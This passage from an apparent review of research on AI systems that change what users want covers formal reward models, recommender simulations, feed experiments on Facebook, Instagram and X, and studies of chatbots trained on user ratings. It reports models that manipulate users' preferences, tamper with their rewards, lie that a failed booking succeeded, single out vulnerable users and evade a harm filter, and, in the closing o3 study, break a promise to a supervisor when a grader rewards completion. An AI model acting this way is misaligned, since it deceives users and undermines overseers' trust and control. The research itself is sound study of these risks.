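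Real groups aren't so neatly arranged. But the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used a model like this to show that two crowds with almost identical members can behave completely differently, so we can't safely infer the effect on a group from the effect on its average member. The EU's guidelines on manipulation are open to this problem because they treat a group as a collection of individuals with an average member.

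A swarm could also sustain a norm after most of a group's members have privately turned against it. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people go along with a norm they reject because they think everyone else accepts it. Asking each tenant what she wants would reveal no change, since the swarm has changed only what she believes about her neighbors. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) looked for pluralistic ignorance in groups of 20 AI agents whose assigned beliefs conflicted with the group's norm. It suggests that such simulations may underestimate how fragile norms are in human societies, where a few open dissenters can set off a rapid collapse. Researchers therefore can't rely on simulated groups to predict how a swarm would affect a real one.

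AI systems can harm a group without changing anyone's opinion or public position. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, objected that the Zurich experiment had damaged r/ChangeMyView because users might no longer trust that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would affect even members who never read one of the AI comments. Each member may be right to be more suspicious, but the forum works only if most members keep trusting one another.

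Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for statistically unusual coordination between accounts. Platforms could do this without measuring users' preferences or deciding which opinions are true. But real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and the operator of a swarm could train it to copy that pattern.

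## A formal model of an AI whose actions change what the user wants

If an AI system changes what its users want, a developer who trains it to satisfy them must decide which of their preferences count, because users may rate the same action differently before and after the change. A platform can look for coordinated accounts without making such a decision. Researchers have modeled the developer's problem mathematically to work out which behavior each way of scoring a system would reward.

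### Fixed and changing rewards

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that makes a series of decisions. A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, it earns the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for.

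For a recommender system, the state might be what a user has watched so far, the actions are the videos it could show next, and the reward is a click. This setup has a single reward function, so it can't represent a change in what the user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) therefore add the user's state of mind, θ (theta), and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

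A developer could instead treat θ as part of the state in an ordinary Markov decision process. But she would still have to choose which θ to use to rate each step, and the user's state of mind at that moment is only one option. With separate reward functions, she can also ask how a user in one state of mind rates what happens to them in another. For example, someone who has quit smoking may not want anyone to offer them a cigarette, even on a day when they would accept it.

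### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his original self at the next step. He rates the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI pushes conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
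| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the developer trains the system to maximize Bob's approval at each moment. The first push scores −100 because the original Bob rates it, and each later push scores +100.

| Steps planned | Never push | Push every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 2 × 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

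Over H steps, pushing every time earns 100(H − 1) − 100 and never pushing earns 10H, so pushing every time earns more once H is above about 2.2. No mix of the two actions earns more than the better of these two policies. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

The totals for pushing combine ratings from the original Bob and the converted Bob. Over all ten steps, the original Bob would give pushing −1,000 and doing nothing 100, while the converted Bob would give pushing 1,000 and doing nothing −1,000. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every state of mind the AI could bring about.

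The model measures influence on Bob against the natural reward evolution, which is the course θ would take (with its probabilities) if the AI always did nothing. A policy influences the person if θ takes a different course under it. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences the person. Moment-by-moment approval creates this incentive for Bob at a horizon of three steps but not at two.

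### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count, testing them on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing this ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but if he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

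In the table, r(θ, t) is the rating that a person in state of mind θ gives step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps. Bob starts as his original self, and the system plans at least three steps.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θ at step t, t) | Pushes | Leaves alone |
| Final | Σ r(θ at the end, t) | Pushes | Encourages until the last step |
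| Initial | Σ r(θ at the start, t) | Leaves alone | Encourages |
| Natural-shift | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the θ he would have had at step t without the AI | Leaves alone | Encourages |
| Constrained | The real-time total, using only policies that leave the course of θ unchanged | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Myopic | r(θ now, this step) | Leaves alone | Encourages |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t), for one chosen state of mind θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
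| Pareto-unambiguous | No total: every θ must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

Developers use something like the real-time objective when they train a recommender system by reinforcement learning on clicks, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. This objective can favor influence that the user never wants. Suppose a user rates inaction at 5 and a push at 0, but a push makes her rate everything higher, so that she then rates inaction at 25 and another push at 20. She always prefers inaction, but three steps of inaction score only 15 in total, while two pushes followed by inaction score 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

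The final objective resembles RLHF, because raters judge a chatbot's answer after reading it. A system can earn a better rating by changing the rater's mind, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. In Bob's case, this incentive exists even when the system plans only one step ahead, because he will rate the push at 100 if the system pushes, but will rate inaction at only 10 if it does nothing.

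Using the initial objective, though it seems safer, can hold users to preferences they would otherwise have dropped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The developer learns what the user wants today, freezes it as a reward model, and trains the system on that. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks, the system will keep him one, and will push him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot could do similar damage by encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user approved of at first but would have come to question.

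Derek's case shows that optimizing a person's initial preferences can also change them. The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the system encourages him, and it continues even after he comes to dislike being a poet and rates each step at −10. The system gains no reward from this change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. The best policy would stay the same however low his later ratings were.

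The natural-shift objective lets the ratings change as they would have without the AI, which avoids holding people to their first answers. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so the system still encourages him. The objective also doesn't reward helping someone improve on the path she was already taking.

Carroll and colleagues introduce the constrained objective to rule out influence. It lets the AI pursue real-time approval as long as θ changes only as it would have without the AI's influence. In most of their examples, however, the best policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing. A tutor that followed this rule could not lead a student to enjoy mathematics unless she would have come to enjoy it anyway.

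Most recommender systems in use are closer to the myopic objective, because they choose each item for its expected immediate engagement. RLHF also fits the myopic objective if each step is a whole reply, but it fits the final objective if each step is a word, so these matches between objectives and real training methods are loose. A myopic system doesn't influence the original Bob, but it keeps influencing him if he is already a conspiracy theorist.

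The privileged objective requires someone to pick the right θ*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Other researchers try to correct a person's answers for known biases. These proposals don't settle how much knowledge is enough or what counts as a bias, and the chosen state of mind may still lead the system to change the person. For example, if θ* is the ambitious Derek, he still ends up an unhappy poet.

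The Pareto-unambiguous objective, also new, allows only policies that are acceptable from every state of mind. Among these, the system must choose one for which no alternative is better from one state of mind and at least as good from all the others. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, only doing nothing is allowed. The objective becomes stricter as AI becomes more persuasive, because a system that can bring about more states of mind has to satisfy all of them, including ones nobody would want to be in.

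These examples prove that every objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often that would happen. They also depend on moral judgments, as the paper acknowledges when it labels outcomes good or bad. A reader who thinks that a life spent on one's greatest ambition is worth some misery might prefer the systems that encourage Derek.

A better formula couldn't fully solve the problem, because very different situations can produce the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes when tired but is glad of once she has energy. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so any formula that uses only the ratings and the way θ changes must either leave both of them alone or push both. One could add more information, such as whether each approves of how the change came about, but then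 that information would be what distinguishes the two cases.

### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests that a developer could avoid trouble by keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward that supports this up to a point. It applies when:

- the world has finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part;
- the person has two possible states of mind, and one particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves her from the original to the new one;
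- she can never go back; and
- some policy earns more per step on average after the change, in the long run, than any policy that avoids the change.

If all of these conditions hold, every best policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. The proof works because the loss from getting her to change happens only once, while the gain grows with every further step. If changing her loses 1,000 points and then earns 1 extra point per step, the gain exceeds the loss after 1,000 steps.

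The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his original self whenever the AI does nothing, but the calculation for him gives the same result. Real people may be more like Bob in this way. Most of the shift from a conversation with a persuasive chatbot had disappeared months later, so a system might have to keep renewing its influence. The theorem also applies to welcome changes. A music service that taught someone to love opera, and then got more clicks from her, could meet every condition.

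Short horizons can also cause problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user rates real news at 5 and a clickbait headline at 8, but after one such headline she is disillusioned and rates everything at 1. A system that plans one step ahead chooses the clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait totals only 8 + 1 = 9. If it stops after those two steps, the user still gets clickbait at the end. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it always chooses news and never shows the clickbait.

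A longer horizon therefore takes into account the reward lost when users stop trusting the system, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a system with more time might also learn how to get users addicted. Testing a few horizons isn't enough to rule out an incentive to influence users. In one of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive.

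Some systems also look more short-sighted than they are. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximize the total time it expects the user to keep watching in that session, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. It chooses only one video at a time, but the total depends on the videos it will show later. If its predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real platforms also filter and reorder their recommendations, and their predictions are imperfect, so how far this happens in practice has to be measured.

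### Earlier attempts to remove the incentive

Several researchers had already tried to design systems that gain nothing from changing people. *Agent Incentives* (2021), one of the main papers in this line of work, analyzes cause-and-effect diagrams like those described earlier. It uses the term "instrumental control incentive" for cases where changing something is a means to reward. It proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender gains nothing by changing those opinions.

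An earlier version, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), warns that this means little if another variable stands in for opinions. For instance, a system that gains from making users emotional might also shift their opinions, without any separate incentive to do so. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that developers usually build the click model from data on past users, whose clicks already reflect how recommendations affected them. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the model and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people even though the original diagram showed no incentive.

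Everitt and colleagues study agents that can tamper with their own reward function. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent is at first mistakenly rewarded for gathering rocks instead of diamonds, and the user corrects the reward function if the agent passes her. The agent can also change the reward function. An ordinary agent changes it to reward both objects, then collects them all. Everitt and colleagues first propose having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If such an agent foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it ignores that possibility, it has no reason to avoid her, so she corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

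Another remedy is to use the reward function that the user would have supplied if the agent had followed a safe policy chosen in advance. Both approaches work in the grid because the user really wants diamonds throughout, but neither covers cases where she changes her mind. An agent that always follows Derek's current wishes would encourage him to become a poet, then stop once he was unhappy.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the problem that nobody can write down which preferences users ought to have. They call a part of the world, such as users' preferences, "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had followed a default course, regardless of how the agent actually affected it.

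In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A slow path earns 1 point and a fast one earns 10, but a person blocks the fast path. The agent could shove him into a river, and an ordinary agent does. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he were still in the way, so it gains nothing by shoving him and takes the slow path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the fast path. The agent can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

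The researchers also simulated a recommender for ten types of users, who became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even a system that recommended topics at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. The panel studies support this for broad political leanings, but on-the-spot choices and opinions on obscure policies are much easier to change by accident.

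Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of incentive that includes side effects, and Derek's case shows why this matters. A system that treats his state of mind as delicate, and rates every step as the ambitious Derek would, has no reason to make him dislike poetry. It still encourages him, and he ends up disliking poetry. The narrower definition is useful to a developer who wants to know what a system gains from influencing people, but the broader one is more informative for a user who wants to know what will happen to her.

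### What the model takes for granted

The model needs an action that counts as doing nothing. For a notification, this could be not sending it, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by votes might show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A company whose feed already shows clickbait might instead treat showing clickbait as doing nothing. Showing news would then count as influence, because it would keep users more trusting than clickbait would, and the constrained objective would forbid it.

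The model also assumes that the developer knows every state of mind the user could be in, how she would rate each action in each one, and how the AI's actions change her state of mind. To learn this, the developer could collect ratings from many people and assume that people in the same state of mind would give the same ratings and change in the same ways. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their case, because choosing an objective is hard even with it. That is a fair defense of a negative result, but anyone who wanted to use the Pareto-unambiguous test on a real product would need that knowledge, and even repeated answers to the same survey question are quite noisy.

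θ also combines beliefs and preferences. Learning accurate rent figures would change the resident's θ, just as coming to care less about quiet would, so an app could have an influence incentive because it gains from informing her. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function. One option they suggest is to rate every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. But current methods of learning from people's ratings don't separate beliefs from preferences well, and somebody would have to decide which beliefs are correct.

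Real-time reward also requires that ratings from different states of mind share a scale. Suppose one point from the converted Bob is worth only a tenth of a point from the original. Each push after the first then earns 10, no more than doing nothing, so pushing never makes up for the initial −100. Bob's choices can't show which scale is right, because they reveal only how he ranks the options in one state of mind at a time.

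The original Bob could try to protect himself by rating a push at −1,000. Pushing would then score −100 over ten steps, less than doing nothing, but 200 over thirteen steps, more than doing nothing. And if the converted Bob could respond, he could raise his own ratings. The Pareto-unambiguous objective avoids this problem because it compares ratings only within the same state of mind.

### Adding a group

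So far the model has described one user. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could also describe a society if θ stood for the society's combined preferences. That would be enough to study a change in public opinion, but it wouldn't show who belongs to which group or whose behavior sets the norm.

A fuller model of the tenants' association would need, at a minimum, a state that includes each member's own θ, with the salience of each of her identities, and the group's norm, such as the share of members who publicly oppose new building. The model would also need rules for how members' actions change the norm, how the norm changes members, and how people join or leave.

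This quickly becomes unmanageable. If each of 100 members can think either as a tenant or as a homeowner, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Recording only how many think as tenants would reduce these to 101, but it would lose the differences between members that mattered in the example of the fake post.

The additions matter because an incentive can be missing from a model of one person but present in a model of the group. Suppose a push lowers one member's rating of the system by 5 points, but her changed behavior shifts the norm, and each of the other 99 members then rates the system 0.1 points higher. A developer who models only her sees a 5-point loss and no reason to push. Across the group, the push raises the total rating by 99 × 0.1 − 5 = 4.9 points, and the system has changed 99 people without showing them anything. Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that indirect effects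 between users can't be reduced to optimizing for each person separately.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, a person's values change by

w × (neighbors' average − own values) + α × (AI's record − own values) + l × (environment − own values) + random noise

where w, α and l are the strengths of social influence, AI influence and learning from experience. The AI's record is a running average of the person's past values, so the assistant pulls her toward who she used to be. The environment stands for the values that work best in current conditions. It differs between groups, and each person has a label for the group she belongs to.

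If the environment changes at a constant speed, a person without neighbors settles into following it with a delay of

(α + λ) ÷ (λ × l) steps

where λ is how fast the AI updates its record. With the paper's default values (α and λ of 0.1, and l of 0.05), the delay is 0.2 ÷ 0.005 = 40 steps. Without AI influence it is 20. In a simulation with a sudden large change in the environment, people with weak AI influence (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while those with strong influence (0.5) stayed badly adapted. They kept using their assistants, because each assistant still matched its user even though both were out of date. So an AI that keeps learning what its user wants can still hold her back, which is a milder form of the lock-in that comes from freezing her initial preferences.

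The result depends on the assumption that an assistant pulls people toward their past values, but a persuasive chatbot might pull them toward new ones. The model also assumes that each environment has a best set of values, which makes it easy to say who has fallen behind but avoids the question of whose ratings should count. It includes groups, but a person's group label never changes and only determines the local conditions she faces. By default, her neighbors are chosen at random, not from her group. The model by Tomašev and colleagues would need changing membership, salience, and norms that respond to members' behavior before it could represent a campaign like the one aimed at the tenants' association.

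Such a model would also need to define inaction for the whole group. If the developer switches off the AI for one member while it keeps influencing the others, that member still hears from them and follows the altered norm. Her natural reward evolution would then include the influence that the developer wanted to measure.

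## What training on clicks and user approval has been found to do

A formal model can show that an objective rewards changing people, but a system trained on that objective may never learn to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if acting on it would improve the system's score, revealed if the training method would lead a system to learn to act on it, given enough data and capacity, and pursued if the system actually does so. A system that pursues an incentive to change people might still fail to change anyone. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to study what systems learn, and companies' existing feeds to study effects on real people.

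### Simulated recommenders

Training a system only on its immediate reward should hide from it any incentive to influence people over time. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns 0.5 points more in that round but loses 1 point in the next, so a learner trained only on immediate reward should defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time and got copied, and often most of the population ended up cooperating. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed performs best could unintentionally select for long-term influence on users in the same way.

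The researchers also simulated a news service whose recommender had to predict what users would click. Whenever it put a topic at the top of the page, users became more interested in that topic. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. In the game, the researchers had solved the problem by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. That method didn't work well in the news simulation.

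*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for long-term engagement. The simulated users drifted toward preferences that they expected the system to satisfy easily. The researchers scored the items users chose by the preferences users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

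| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so much that its recommendations would have been worthless to them originally. Training on all three scores prevented most of this. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. They also say they chose a setup in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may differ.

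Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 political posts. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own. The recommender learned to identify a left-wing user's politics, show her mainly right-wing posts for a while, and then switch to left-wing ones. If she has a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing post, and seeing ten of them raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to the simulation's maximum of 0.75, this strategy earns an average of 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 from showing her only left-wing posts. The system exploited this effect with every user except the centrist.

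The two political simulations rest on nearly opposite assumptions. In the news service, showing people something makes them like it more, while in the other simulation, showing them the opposing side hardens them against it. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite social media studies that found such hardening. But in Coppock's experiments, people of both parties moved in the direction of the information they read, which suggests that hardening isn't the usual response. The simulations therefore show that standard training methods can find and use a way of changing users if one exists, but they can't show which ways exist.

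### Language models trained on simulated approval

Companies can also train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies.

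The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted support for something like drug use or theft, and it agreed with even the most extreme political views. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead.

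In these experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for a conversation resembling therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the simulated users in that setting reward bad replies, and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still learn to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

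This happens because the scoring rewards a model for treating users differently. Suppose 2 users in 100 would give a harmful reply a thumbs-up and a responsible reply a thumbs-down, while the other 98 would do the reverse. A model that treats everyone responsibly earns 98 thumbs-up, one that treats everyone harmfully earns 2, and only one that distinguishes between the two groups earns all 100. Developers want chatbots to adapt to each user, and here the same ability let the model single out the vulnerable ones.

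The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less able to recognize this as harmful.

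Standard tests missed much of the problem too. Training on user ratings often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the model safer for vulnerable users. Reading conversations from the training setting would be a better check, but with 2% of users vulnerable, an auditor who read 50 at random would still have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none from a vulnerable user.

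The model didn't need to plan far ahead to learn any of this, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't noticeably increase. But most of what the model learned was to please or deceive users, which needn't change what they want. For example, the user who asked for encouragement to take drugs already wanted it. The undecided users come closest to a case of changed preferences, but the researchers had specified that people who took the harmful action would enjoy it and might then give better ratings. They acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward such replies, which seems likely.

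### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on real users changed existing feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what randomly chosen consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. They published the results in 2023.

George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports on an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users got their posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the platforms' algorithms. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and feelings about the opposing party didn't measurably change over periods of up to three months. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*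 reports that these attitudes and feelings also didn't measurably change in an experiment that reduced the number of reshared posts.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months, some of the 23,377 Facebook users in the study saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, while a control group kept its usual feed. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The researchers found no effect on any of eight measures, including hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

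Political posts made up only about 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so the experiment changed less political content than the 17.5-point drop in the share of posts from like-minded sources might suggest. If the like-minded share of political posts also fell by 17.5 points, the experiment replaced about 0.069 × 0.175 = 1.2% of the feed, or one post in 80, with political posts from other sources. Most of the like-minded posts it removed may have been about topics such as children and vacations. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included non-political posts because they can also carry cues about political identity, but these posts were probably less influential than arguments about the election.

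### Changing the feed on X

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects, and the researchers ran both without the company's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). For ten days, a browser extension used AI to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down in each person's feed.

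People felt warmer toward the opposing party when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the shift was about as large as the usual change in the United States over three years. According to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026), the effect appeared across political affiliations. This experiment targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas Nyhan and colleagues moved everything from like-minded sources, which may be why this experiment found an effect and theirs did not.

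In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), including making them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other one.

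Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by changes in which accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some people responded by following conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they returned to a chronological feed. People who followed their first conservative account can't account for the whole effect of switching the algorithm on, because the proportion following any such account rose by only 3.7 percentage points. If only their views had changed, each would have had to move by more than 3 standard deviations. The rest of the shift probably came from the posts the algorithm showed directly, or from people who already followed conservative accounts and added more.

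Another possible explanation is that the 24% who used the chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one were unusually sensitive to what the algorithm showed them. About three times as many people took part in the half of the experiment that switched the algorithm off as in the half that switched it on (3,759, compared with 1,206), so a lack of data doesn't explain the missing effect of switching it off.

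If Gauthier and colleagues are right, switching an algorithm off is a poor way to measure its past influence. A regulator who tried it on X would have found no effect and might have concluded that the algorithm never had one. Meta's experiments had this limitation too, since they changed feeds that had for years been shaping whom people followed.

The results from the two companies also conflict less than they seem to. The estimated effect on X was 0.12 SD, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of that size or larger, so a true effect of, say, 0.08 SD would fit both. The experiments also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in which issues people considered most important and how they judged the news but, like the Meta studies, none in hostility between the parties. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests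 that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which fits the panel evidence. The ranking of issues is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring how much weight people give to the things they care about, though a feed full of posts about immigration might only have kept immigration on people's minds.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that users felt worse about the opposing side after reading tweets ranked by engagement than after reading tweets in chronological order. It adds that an algorithm may affect what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. Someone switched to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm, so comparing that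 person with other users can't measure this effect.

### Sycophancy and short-term ratings

Chatbots often agree with users and flatter them, a tendency called sycophancy. Training on user approval probably contributes, because people like hearing that they are right. However, Williams and colleagues note that sycophancy could also come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers, and that how much each contributes remains unclear. In the political setting they tested, the model was already quite sycophantic, and training on ratings made it more so.

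The best evidence involving real raters concerns their beliefs. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead raters into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. These raters were mistaken about whether an answer was correct, but nothing suggests that their preferences changed.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on user ratings causes problems beyond flattery. Developers collect these ratings during or soon after a conversation, and so assume that what users like in the moment is also good for them later. But someone who has just argued with a friend may prefer a chatbot that takes her side, even if she would be better off apologizing. The paper cites research in which sycophantic AI made people see themselves as less responsible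 for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. It also cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise eroded.

The paper is a review, and many of the harms it lists have no direct link to how developers trained the systems. For example, a doctor could lose skills by relying on a very accurate tool that was never trained on ratings. Denton and colleagues accept that training isn't the only cause, and they also report benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among AI companion users who already have a moderate social life. But they don't need every example to support their basic argument, which is that a rating given at the end of a conversation can't reflect consequences that appear a year later.

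If a developer asked users after a year how satisfied they were and trained the chatbot on the answers, this would penalize advice that people came to regret. It would also reward the chatbot for changing people so that they don't regret its advice, much as the final objective rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Measures that depend less on the user's opinion, such as whether a doctor can still make a diagnosis without help, would avoid this problem for skills, but there is no comparable test of whether someone has the right friends or values.

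### Siding with the grader

Pleasing a rater and doing what the user wants usually lead to the same behavior, so it is hard to tell which one a model has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, found a way to separate them. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the automated grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developer, and the second if it follows its grader.

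In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

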